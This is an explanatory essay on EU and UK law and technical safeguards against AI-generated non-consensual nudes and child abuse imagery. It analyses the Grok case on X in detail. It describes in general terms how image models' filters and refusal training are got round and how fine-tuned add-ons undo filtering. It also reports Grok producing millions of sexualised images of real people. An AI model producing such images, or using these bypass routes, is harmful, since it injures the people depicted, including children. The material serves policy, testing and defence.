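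An image model learns from the pictures in its training data, so the earliest safeguard is to remove some of them. Removing CSAM is the minimum, but it isn't enough, because image models can combine things they learned separately. A model trained on pictures of astronauts and pictures of horses can draw an astronaut on a horse. Similarly, a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to produce abuse imagery even if its training data contains none. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend keeping images of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to do this.

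*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 automatic ways to find children in a dataset. The best one found 93.9% of the pictures that showed a child, but it also flagged 35% of those that didn't. In a dataset of two billion pictures, of which 7% show children, it would miss about 8.5 million pictures of children.

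They then trained image models from scratch, with and without the filter. They could not test these models for CSAM, so they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, which requires a model to combine the filtered concept (children) with an unfiltered one (glasses). Human raters judged the results. With the filtered models, a user needed at most 12 attempts to have a 95% chance of getting such an image, so more than one attempt in five succeeded. The filter did have some effect, since the children in the images looked at least six years older than those from the unfiltered models.

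The models were small by commercial standards, and glasses are an imperfect substitute for nudity. But Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work even less well on larger datasets, where more pictures of children get past the filter. A provider could also remove nude pictures, so that it filters for both parts of the combination, but the study didn't test that.

To prevent fake nudes of adults, the obvious step is to remove nude pictures from the training data. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2, an open image model, left out pictures that a classifier had scored as very likely to be explicit, yet other researchers later got explicit images from it. Filtering also has drawbacks. The child filter removed 27% of the smaller dataset, and one of the filtered models became worse at drawing playgrounds. A more drastic filter can work. One research team removed all pictures of people and could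 no longer get its model to draw any, but few customers would want a photo editor that can't draw people.

### Training the model to refuse

In refusal training, the developer trains the model on many examples of prohibited requests, each paired with the response it should give, until it declines similar requests. This suits chatbots in which a language model reads the request first. An image model can't answer in words, so its developer can train it to return a harmless image instead, such as a clothed figure. Recital 12 also mentions "safe prompt design". For example, the provider of the photo app could add an instruction to every request telling the model to keep people clothed.

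Refusal training fails when a request doesn't resemble the training examples. Users can describe the same picture indirectly or spread the request over several steps, and the developer can't anticipate every version. The model can also refuse people with a legitimate need, such as a doctor who wants an anatomical drawing.

When refusals fail, the resulting images can still be of high quality. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes a test of five open image models, some with built-in safety mechanisms and some that users had retrained to get round such restrictions. The researchers automatically turned captions from ordinary news stories into requests for sexual, violent, hateful and other harmful images. The models largely kept their normal picture quality, and the harmful images were good enough to use for abuse or disinformation.

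### Screening requests and photographs

The remaining safeguards work outside the model. A prompt filter checks the user's request before the image model receives it. The simplest kind searches for forbidden words, which is fast but error-prone. When Creţu and colleagues searched picture captions for words that can refer to children, "brat" also matched "celebration". A language model that reads the whole conversation makes fewer mistakes of this kind and can detect when a series of edits is leading towards a nude image. However, it costs more to run and can still misjudge what a user wants.

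For an image editor, the uploaded photograph matters as much as the written request, because "make it more summery" is harmless for a picture of a garden but could produce a harmful image from a picture of a classmate. The provider can check whether the photograph shows a person and whether that person looks under 18.

Age checks on images are unreliable. On one benchmark of 2,000 web pictures, the best method that used only the image was Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, which detected 86.1% of the pictures that included a child. The benchmark included drawings and pictures showing only part of a body, so clear portraits are probably easier. A provider can rely less on age checks by blocking edits that undress a person of any age. It would then need the checks only for borderline requests.

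### Checking the finished picture

An output filter is a separate classifier that examines each picture before the user sees it. Unlike a prompt filter, it doesn't depend on how the user phrased the request. If the picture shows exposed genitals, the app can withhold it.

But the classifier can't detect consent, because a nude image looks the same whether or not the person shown agreed to the edit. It also can't tell from the picture alone whether an adult face belongs to a real person. In an editor, the provider can partly address this by comparing the result with the uploaded photograph and blocking any edit that exposes more of the body. That check isn't possible when a generator starts from text, because there is no original photograph to compare.

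Many platforms already detect CSAM by matching files against digital fingerprints of known abuse images. This does little against a generator, because its pictures are new. British regulators have also concluded that matching is not enough for social networks. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that rules Ofcom finalised in November 2026 will require large platforms to look for abuse images in public posts even if nobody has fingerprinted them. The rules still need Parliament's approval.

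A provider that combines filters needs to test them together as well as separately, because their failures may be related. If a prompt filter stops 90% of prohibited requests and an output filter, tested separately, stops 90% of prohibited pictures, the two together stop 99% as long as their failures are unrelated. But the requests that get past the prompt filter may also tend to produce pictures that the output filter misses. If the output filter catches only half of those pictures, the total drops to 95%.

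### Limits on use, abuse detection and reports

Usage restrictions make repeated attempts harder. A provider can require an account, cap the number of edits or switch off a risky feature for new users. In the earlier example of the former partner, one attempt in a hundred succeeded, so 200 attempts gave him about an 87% chance of getting a fake nude. If the app suspends his account after five blocked requests, his chance falls to about 5%. This only helps if he can't easily open more accounts, since 40 accounts would again allow him 200 attempts.

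Abuse detection looks for patterns across many requests, such as 30 blocked edits of different girls in the same school uniform, because a single blocked edit could be a misunderstanding. When the provider finds such a pattern, it can close the account and, where the law allows, report the user. But detection needs records of what people upload and ask for, and these are often private.

The last measure on the list is "notice and action", a way for people to report an image and get the provider to respond. The harm has usually begun by then, but the victim's report can reveal a gap that testers missed, and the provider can fingerprint the original photograph to stop further edits of it. The provider can test this channel before launch by filing mock reports and timing the response. The channel also needs enough staff to handle a growing number of reports. NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for reports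 of child sexual exploitation, received 67,000 reports of AI-generated CSAM in 2024, up from 4,700 the year before, according to *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026).

### Why safeguards don't travel with open weights

The filters, account limits and reporting channels described above run on the provider's servers, so someone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without them. The remaining safeguards are data cleaning and refusal training, which shape the weights themselves.

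Further training can undo these too. After Creţu and colleagues retrained their filtered models on a small set of ordinary pictures of children, users needed at most one more attempt than with the unfiltered models. They also simulated a perfect filter by testing an older image model on a cartoon character invented after the model was trained. At first, no request produced the character, but after some extra training, 87 of 100 pictures showed it wearing glasses. The researchers conclude that current child filtering gives open-weight models no protection.

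People who adapt models this way often share the results as small add-on files that change how a much larger model behaves. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, 2025) examined the public descriptions of thousands of model variants on Hugging Face and Civitai, two popular sharing sites. Almost 35,000 of the variants were for making pictures of specific, identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of roughly 430 times each. Of these variants, 96% targeted women, from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

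The study looked at descriptions rather than what people made, so it can't show how many downloads led to fake nudes, though many descriptions indicated that this was the purpose. The UK government's factsheet on a new British law, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), mentions a webpage that linked to models adapted to imitate 128 named victims of child sexual abuse.

Once a model is public, the sharing sites are in a better position than its developer to stop such add-ons. But Civitai reported that its users had trained hundreds of thousands of new add-ons in one month, far too many for people to test by generating and inspecting pictures.

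### What test results can prove

Providers who keep their models on their own servers can measure how often their safeguards fail. A good result can still mean many victims. Take a service that receives 5 million requests a day, of which 0.1% seek prohibited images, and whose safeguards block 99% of those:

5,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 50

The service produces 50 prohibited images a day, or about 18,000 a year. Blocking 99.9% of prohibited requests would reduce this to five a day, but stricter filters also refuse more lawful requests. If the service wrongly blocked only 1% of its lawful requests, it would refuse almost 50,000 a day, ten for each prohibited request it stopped. Providers therefore have a commercial reason to keep filters loose.

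The provider doesn't know its true failure rate before release and has to estimate it from tests. Imagine that testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get a prohibited image and all of them fail. If the true failure rate of the safeguards is p, the chance of such a clean result in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is approximately:

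p ≈ 3 / n

By this calculation, 3,000 clean tests can't rule out a failure rate just under 0.1%, or about five images a day on this service.

| Clean tests | Failure rate they can't rule out | Possible images a day, with 5,000 prohibited requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Just under 1% | 50 |
| 3,000 | Just under 0.1% | 5 |
| 15,000 | Just under 0.02% | 1 |
| 150,000 | Just under 0.002% | 1 every 10 days |

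Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble what users will do. Testers could reach 3,000 attempts by trying each of 60 requests on 50 photographs. If success depends mainly on the wording of the request, those attempts are closer to 60 independent tests than to 3,000, and the bound rises to about 5%. Real users also learn from each other which requests work. A provider should therefore vary the wording, the language and the photographs, and include testers who try to get past the filters.

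A law that requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the material can't sensibly require that no prohibited image ever appears, since no amount of testing could prove that. The provider can record the measured failure rate, the upper bound and the number of images it expects per day, and keep improving the safeguards for as long as is reasonable. A larger service needs more tests to show that it will produce only a few such images. Whether a given number is low enough remains a legal judgement about what is "reasonable and adequate".

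Creţu and colleagues suggest measuring effort instead. A developer decides how long a determined user should have to work for one success, then checks whether the model meets that target. At a failure rate of 1%, a user needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of success, which takes about 50 minutes at ten seconds each. One of their example targets is 20 years, which would require a failure rate of about one in 21 million at the same speed. Nobody could confirm a rate that low by testing, but the calculation shows that blocking 99% of attempts is far from enough to make abuse impractical.

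### The legal obstacle to testing for CSAM

A company can test whether its system produces fake nudes by using photographs of adults who have explicitly consented. Nobody can give such consent for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and producing it is generally a crime whatever the reason. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that in the United States even a failed attempt to produce it is illegal. A tester who prompts a system for CSAM may therefore commit an offence even if the safeguards block the image.

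This risk remains despite the exception in recital 13 for "red-teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), because the exception applies only where national law already protects the testers. Recital 15 confirms that prosecutors can still bring criminal charges for conduct that the ban also covers.

The recital is also narrow. It covers evaluating whether a system complies with this ban, but it is less clear whether that includes generating images to train a better filter or sending images to a specialist contractor for a second opinion.

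A company that tests directly for such images may put its staff at risk of prosecution, but without that testing it will find it harder to show that its safeguards "demonstrably" work, as expected under recital 12. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision, could be a sensible place for this testing, but the Act doesn't exempt it from national criminal law there.

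### Testing without making the material

Providers can learn a lot without producing any abuse images. One method is to test with a harmless proxy, such as a child wearing glasses. If a filter meant to keep children out of a model's pictures fails to block that combination, there is little reason to trust it to block a harmful one. A model's failure to draw the proxy is weaker evidence that it is safe, because it may still be able to draw abuse images.

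A provider can also test the parts separately. It can disconnect the image model, so that no picture can result, and check whether the prompt filter stops prohibited requests. It can test the nudity classifier on lawful pictures of adults and the age estimator on ordinary photographs of clothed children. These tests don't show how the parts work together, so they would miss related failures. The provider should still take legal advice, since the law on attempts and on written material varies.

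A third approach examines the model's internal workings. Suriyakumar and colleagues designed theirs, called Gaussian probing, for the add-on files on sharing sites. Image models of this type start from random noise and turn it into a picture step by step. The method loads the add-on into its base model, feeds in random noise without any written request, and records the activity in chosen layers at each step. It never converts the result into a viewable image. It then averages the recordings:

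Φ = (1/m) × (H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₘ)

Here m is the number of noise samples, H is the average internal activity for one sample, and Φ is the add-on's profile. A classifier compares this profile with those of add-ons whose training data is known.

In the controlled experiments, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained 1,000 add-ons on harmless pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, and used 1,024 noise samples for each. They covered three base models and varied the training settings so that the classifier couldn't rely on irrelevant traces of how each file was made. They also tested add-ons from Civitai and CSAM add-ons accessed lawfully through authorised organisations. They report that the method reliably detected both pornographic and CSAM add-ons.

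A simpler method that used only the raw weights sometimes scored better in the controlled tests. Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute this to the method recognising particular datasets rather than the kind of content, which would make it less dependable on new files. Their own method, Gaussian probing, detects whether somebody trained an add-on directly on prohibited material, but it doesn't cover abilities that arise from combining add-ons or merging models, a limit that matters more for the photo app. It also can't measure how well a finished app's filters work. Gaussian probing is therefore more useful to a sharing site than to the provider of a general image editor.

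### The British scheme for authorised testers

The United Kingdom plans a more direct solution, which is to change its law. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) explains that under the existing law, developers could be criminally liable for creating and possessing abuse images, even during safety tests. The UK government argued in a policy paper on the change that developers therefore couldn't identify when safeguards failed or verify that their fixes worked.

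The new law received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). It allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that authorise particular people or organisations to test AI models and give those testers a defence to the relevant offences. In Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the minister, Lord Hanson, presents this defence to the House of Lords. PublicTechnology names AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The scheme covers non-consensual intimate images and extreme pornography as well as CSAM, according to Hanson's *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025).

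Alongside this permission, the statute makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator made or adapted for producing child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence was not in force at Royal Assent (*Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026). According to the government's factsheet, it targets offenders who optimise models for abuse, not ordinary AI developers.

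An authorised British tester will know its legal position, which a tester in the EU may not. But everyone else has to wait for authorisation, and the defence cannot be used until the regulations are made. It also permits testing without requiring it, so a developer that would rather not know the results can leave its model untested.

The British defence doesn't protect anyone testing in Germany or Ireland. An EU provider could in principle ask an authorised organisation in Britain to test its system. The organisation would send back only the results, because moving the images across the border could be an offence. To give testers in the EU the same legal certainty, member states would need matching defences in their criminal law.

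### Marking AI-made images

Article 50(2) requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect that AI made or altered it. The duty now applies to both old and new systems. The European Commission's *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, published in May 2026, interprets this duty. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the draft says that no single technique is currently good enough, so providers have to combine several. For example, a photo-editing tool could put a label in the file's metadata and an invisible watermark in the picture. It would have to mark a picture after removing an object or altering a face, but not after a minor colour adjustment.

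A voluntary code of practice covers the technical details. The second draft appeared in March 2026, and the Commission planned to publish the final version in June. Under the draft guidelines, signing the code would have much the same effect as signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The July 2026 amendments allow the Commission to set common rules if it finds the code inadequate.

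A mark, like a visible label, does little for the victim of a sexual image, since pupils who share a fake nude of a classmate often know it is fake. Covington notes that under the draft guidelines, a labelled deepfake can still be illegal. An offender who runs an open model at home can also leave the mark out. The mark could still help police who find an abuse image and need to know quickly whether there is a real child to rescue.

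## What did the Grok case show?

In December 2025 the social network X gave all its users a photo editor that seems to have had few of these safeguards. The editor was part of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which also owned X. Within two weeks, people had used the editor to make millions of sexualised pictures, many of them from photographs of real women and children.

### How the images spread

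Grok has a public account on X. Users could ask it to alter a photograph someone else had posted, and the account would publish the result where anyone could see it, including the person in the photograph. According to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026), Musk announced on 29 December that users could now edit any image on the platform with one click.

Interest in Grok's images rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared one of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Users asked it to undress women and children, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses. Some of the women were famous, while others seemed to be ordinary X users.

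Governments reacted quickly. By 6 January, Britain's technology secretary had demanded urgent action and the European Commission had denounced Grok, according to Fortune (2026). Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations.

xAI restricted the feature in steps. On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), it limited image generation on X to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images, but it also meant that people could still undress strangers if they paid. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users, as Holyrood reports. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

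The new limits applied only to X, so users could still make sexual images in private on Grok's own app and website. In June, dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok.com, according to a Wired investigation summarised in Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly.

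### How many images there were

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. CCDH used an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, to classify each image by whether it was photorealistic, whether it was sexualised and how old the people in it looked. Staff then checked by hand every image that appeared to show a child, according to Red Hot Cyber.

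The model classed 12,995 of the images as sexualised, and 101 of these appeared to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the totals that CCDH calculated from this sample, 3,002,712 sexualised images and 23,338 of children. The second figure is simply the sample result scaled up:

101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

This figure rests on only 101 images, and another random sample could easily have contained 85 or 115. The usual 95% margin of error gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The manual check removed pictures that the model had wrongly flagged but couldn't catch any it had missed, so the true number could also be higher.

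The total of three million has a margin of random error of only about 1% either way, so the classifier's mistakes matter more. Red Hot Cyber reports its accuracy as an F1 score of 95%, a measure lowered by both false alarms and missed cases. The true total would be about 2.7 million if all the errors were false alarms and about 3.3 million if they were all missed cases.

The definition of "sexualised" makes a bigger difference than either. CCDH included anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as sexual poses and sexual fluids, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. It didn't look at users' requests, so the total includes pictures of invented people and perhaps some that people made of themselves. This means that not all of the three million images are non-consensual.

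Similarly, the 23,000 images of children are not necessarily child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the legal sense. One example is a schoolgirl's selfie that a user altered to show her in a bikini. This is plainly abusive, but it may not meet the definition in Directive 2011/93/EU, which covers depictions of sexually explicit conduct and of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) writes of "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, which the estimate does not support.

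Two other teams made their own counts. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of Grok's images and another to decide whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They call their count conservative. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analyzes more than 20,000 images and 50,000 user requests.

| Researchers | What they counted | Share of images | Estimated total |
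|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | People in minimal attire | 53% | None given |
| Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million in nine days |
| CCDH | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 3 million in 11 days |
| CCDH | Sexualised images of apparent children | 0.5% | 23,000 in 11 days |

AI Forensics also found that 2% of the images showed people who looked 18 or younger. That figure includes images that weren't sexual, so it can't be compared with CCDH's 0.5%. The three teams used different definitions but agree that roughly half of the images Grok posted showed people in very little clothing.

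None of these counts separates pictures that show intimate parts from pictures of people in swimwear, although the ban that followed depends on that difference. There is some evidence of worse material. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) reports that the foundation's researchers saw users of a dark web forum sharing topless pictures of girls, which the users said they had made with Grok. The researchers could not necessarily confirm this from the pictures themselves.

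X was also slow to remove images. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the sample were still public on X. Even after X removed a post, people could still open the image through its direct link, according to Engadget.

### Why the Commission used the Digital Services Act

On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It could do very little under the AI Act at that point. The ban on sexual imagery did not exist yet, and none of the older prohibitions covered such images. A general chatbot isn't a high-risk system, and generative systems did not yet have to mark their output. The duties on the most capable models already applied, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

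The DSA, by contrast, was fully in force. Its strictest duties apply to "very large online platforms", which the Commission designates once they reach 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission had already designated X and had been investigating it under the DSA since December 2023.

The DSA also fit the case better, because it regulates what happens on a platform, while the AI Act mostly regulates products, and Grok's pictures did much of their damage because X published them. Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. People had to look for those videos to see them, whereas Grok posted its pictures on a major social network, often in reply to the victim.

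### What X had to assess

Both laws use the term "systemic risk", but they define it differently. Under the AI Act, a risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which leaves room to argue that fake nudes don't count. Article 34 of the DSA, in the text that the Council of the EU published, has no such condition. It lists four groups of risks that every very large platform must assess:

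- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including dignity, privacy and the rights of the child
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm in relation to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

Fake nudes of women and children can fall under three of these at once. X therefore couldn't leave them out just because small image models also make them.

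The platform must assess risks from the design of its service and "related systems", and from the way people use them. It must consider how its recommendation algorithms, content moderation, terms of service, advertising and data practices affect each risk. It must also consider deliberate manipulation of the service and how quickly illegal content could spread. The assessment must take into account how severe and how probable each risk is, and the platform must keep the supporting documents for at least three years.

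X had to carry out a risk assessment once a year, but under Article 34 a platform must also assess any new feature likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks before deploying it. This requirement is close to what people usually mean by a risk assessment before release, and it applied to X when the company launched the editor in December 2025.

The DSA doesn't define "critical impact", but a button that lets anyone alter another person's photograph and publish the result is very different from a chatbot that draws what a user describes. X could have realised this before the 14-fold increase in images. X could argue that Grok had been part of the platform since 2024 and that the December update merely made an existing function easier to use, but that argument would be weak given this difference. MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* makes a similar point about foreseeability, since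 non-consensual sexual images were already one of the best-known risks of generative AI.

Article 35 then requires the platform to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. Its examples include changing the design of the service, testing algorithms, adapting content moderation and protecting children. For the Grok editor, X could have blocked edits that remove clothing, switched off edits of other people's photographs or kept the results private until a filter had checked them.

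Under Article 42, the platform must send the results to the Commission and to the regulator in its home country, which for X is Ireland. *EC probes Grok, X* (Mann, 2026) reports that the Commission's announcement cites Article 42(2). The citation may be a mistake, because paragraph 2 covers the staffing and accuracy of content moderation, while the duty to submit risk reports is in paragraph 4. An independent auditor must also check the platform every year.

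### What the Commission suspects

In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission says it suspects that X failed to assess and mitigate the risks of building Grok into its platform. It also suspects that X did not carry out a separate assessment of Grok's features before deploying them and send the Commission the report. The Commission has extended its older case to cover X's planned switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts.

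The second suspicion should be easier to prove than the first, because it depends only on whether X sent a report before the launch. Judging whether X's safeguards were "effective" takes a lot of evidence.

Vergnolle read the three annual risk reports that X has published and found that none mentions Grok as a possible risk. One of them calls CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but still rates its spread as a "low risk item". The reports also treat protecting minors mainly as keeping children off the platform or checking their age, which doesn't protect a child whose photograph someone else uploads.

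Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or one of its related systems. In either case, X had to include it in the reports. X could object that Grok is a separate product from another company. Vergnolle's conclusion seems right at least for the Grok account on X, which posts like any other user, but is less obvious for the standalone app.

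### Where the case stands

More than ten months after opening the case, the Commission has apparently not issued preliminary findings, accepted commitments from X or imposed a fine over Grok. Vergnolle, writing on 3 December 2026, treats the outcome as open. The Commission said at the start that it could order interim measures if X made no meaningful changes, but there is no sign that it has done so. X had already announced its second round of restrictions before the case opened.

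News reports about X and the DSA often concern a separate matter that doesn't settle anything about Grok. In late 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it considered the platform's blue checkmarks deceptive. X is challenging that fine in the EU's General Court with the support of the US Justice Department, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X after the US backs* (2026). In July 2026 the Commission provisionally accepted changes X had proposed after a fine, according to dpa-AFX's *EU-Verfahren* (2026).

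Ten months is not unusually long for a DSA case. The investigation behind the €120 million fine took two years. On the day Vergnolle's article appeared, the Commission announced preliminary findings against Meta in a case it had opened in April 2024 (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)). But the Commission had promised to treat the Grok case as a priority, and a decision in 2028 would do little to help a victim who complained in January.

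The Meta case also suggests what the Commission expects from a risk assessment. The Commission faults Meta for failing to study specific tactics that scammers used repeatedly, such as fake videos of public figures. By that standard, X would have had to examine the requests that people typically use to undress someone in a photograph, not just state that Grok might produce illegal content.

If the Commission reaches preliminary findings against X, the company can inspect the file and reply. In a final decision, the Commission could fine X up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

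### The company's defence

In November 2026, SpaceXSI, Musk's AI business and now a subsidiary of his rocket company SpaceX, responded to lawsuits from Virginia and Oregon, whose attorneys general accuse it of breaking consumer protection law. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*, quotes its statement that explicit images of real people without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. The company said it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it closes accounts and informs the police.

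Virginia's attorney general alleges that the company removed safeguards that are standard in the industry and advertised a "spicy mode" to attract users to a product that was falling behind. No court has tested these claims yet.

Even if the company's account is entirely correct, it mainly describes what X did after the launch. The DSA also requires X to assess the risks beforehand, and a quick repair doesn't replace that assessment. The argument about bad actors doesn't help X much either, because Article 34 expressly includes risks from the way people use a service.

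### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, also applies because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has opened an inquiry into Grok's sexual imagery, and civil society organisations asked a court in Amsterdam for an urgent order, according to MediaLaws.

Article 35 of the GDPR separately requires a company to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, particularly if it uses new technology. An image-editing tool that alters photographs of strangers, including children, on a huge scale very probably meets this test.

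The company must first describe what it will do with the data and why. It then assesses whether this is necessary and proportionate, what risks it poses to the people concerned, and how to reduce them. For Grok, those people include everyone whose photograph is on X, most of whom have never used the editor. If a high risk remains despite the planned measures, the company must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The DSA does not require such a consultation, and a platform only has to send in its report.

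The GDPR also applies regardless of how many users a service has. It therefore covers Grok's own app and website, while the Commission's DSA case concerns Grok's features on X.

| Law | Who had to act | What it required before the launch | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 34 | X | An assessment of any feature likely to have a critical impact | In force and enforceable |
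| GDPR, Article 35 | The company responsible for the data processing | An impact assessment if a high risk was likely | In force and enforceable |
| AI Act, Article 55 | xAI, for models with systemic risk | An assessment of systemic risks, which may not include sexual images | In force for new models, but not enforceable |
| AI Act, ban on sexual imagery | xAI | Adequate safeguards, with no assessment by name | Did not exist |

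### What the AI Act required of xAI

Grok 4 is above the threshold for systemic risk, but xAI released it in July 2025, shortly before the duties on such models began. Providers have until August 2027 to bring these older models into compliance. xAI could therefore argue that Article 55 didn't yet apply to Grok 4, although it might have applied to a later version if that counted as a new model.

xAI had also signed the Code's safety and security chapter, so it should at least have considered sexual images as a possible systemic risk, although it could still have decided that they weren't one. If it had classed them as systemic, one-click editing of strangers' photographs could well have been the kind of change that requires a full new assessment before release.

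The Commission could do little if xAI ignored all this. Until 2 August 2026 it had no power under the Act to fine providers of general-purpose models or to demand information from them. The AI Office could ask xAI questions informally, but xAI didn't have to answer. xAI was also still within the year in which the Office treated signatories as acting in good faith.

### Would today's rules have made a difference?

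If X launched the same editor with the same safeguards in December 2026, the ban would apply to it. Grok's editor was not intended only for sexual images, so the Commission would have to show that nudes of real people or CSAM were a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and that the safeguards were inadequate. A few dozen tests with photographs of consenting adults could settle whether nudes were such an outcome. If the editor produced topless pictures as readily as reported, X and xAI would find it hard to defend the release.

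But the ban would not cover most of CCDH's three million images if, as seems likely, they mainly show people in ordinary bikinis or underwear. Some of the pictures Engadget describes, of women in transparent bikinis or wearing only dental floss, could reveal enough to be covered.

The restriction that X announced on 14 January goes further than the Article 5 ban by stopping Grok from showing real people in bikinis at all. A provider that only wanted to comply with Article 5 could allow such edits again. Users would then see much the same wave of images in their feeds, except for the worst ones.

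The ban would have made a clearer difference to what happened afterwards. Grok's app and website are AI systems independently of X, so the provider couldn't have restricted the X account and left the app unrestricted. It would also have had to correct misuse that others reported. Once guides to bypassing the filters were public, failing to act on them would itself have been a breach.

Timing is harder to fix. Grok posted most of the images in nine days, and no EU authority can investigate and decide a case in that time. The rules could have prevented the images only by changing what xAI did before the launch. X already had an express duty to assess the feature, with fines of up to 6% of turnover for failing to do so, and it seems to have launched anyway. Clubic reports that SpaceX later estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing.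 A company may still release a feature quickly if it expects to pay such sums months or years later.

### Was a ban needed?

Vergnolle doubts that new legal provisions are the best answer when regulators have not vigorously enforced existing ones. She argues that if the Commission can't get results in a case about sexual images of children, it will hardly do better with disinformation or addictive design. MediaLaws also argues that there are ample legal grounds for action and that the real difficulty is enforcement. The DSA requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk, the GDPR restricts what they may do with people's photographs, and national criminal law covers many of the images themselves.

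In recital 11, by contrast, the European Parliament and Council of the EU describe an urgent need for an explicit prohibition, because these systems make abuse possible on a large scale. They also wanted to clarify what providers and deployers have to do.

For X itself, Vergnolle has the better argument. The DSA required X to assess the editor before launching it, named the relevant harms and allowed for heavy fines. A company that ignored all this would probably have ignored one more prohibition too. EU Reporter's *Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen, who said the investigation would show whether X had treated citizens' rights as "collateral damage of its service". She evidently thought the law already protected those rights.

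The argument doesn't work for most other companies. A nudification website with 200,000 users is far below the DSA's threshold of 45 million, so it doesn't have to assess systemic risks. The DSA does require smaller services that host content to act on reports of illegal material, but MediaLaws points out that victims have to report each image, and that others can upload it again elsewhere. The EU's directive on violence against women makes only some sexual deepfakes a crime, and it is aimed at the people who create and share them.

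The ban and the DSA also deal with different parts of the problem on X. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh argues that the problem extends well beyond Grok, and quotes a post that offers readers a way to see their neighbour without clothes. The ban can apply to the company behind such a tool, while the DSA covers X's decision to leave the post up or remove it. Marsh adds that X blocked his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, from researching the problem, and he wants the Commission to do more.

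A ban therefore filled a real gap in the law, but mainly for systems other than Grok on X. Although the Grok case persuaded politicians to act, it was one of the few in which the company already had a strict duty to assess the risk.

### The DSA assessment as the first point of entry

In the amending regulation, the legislators also try to fit the AI Act and the DSA together. Recital 32 concerns AI systems that are built into a very large platform or search engine, or that qualify as one themselves. For these systems, the "first point of entry" is the risk assessment, mitigation and audit under Articles 34, 35 and 37 of the DSA. The legislators also explain in this recital why the Commission should supervise such systems under the AI Act as well.

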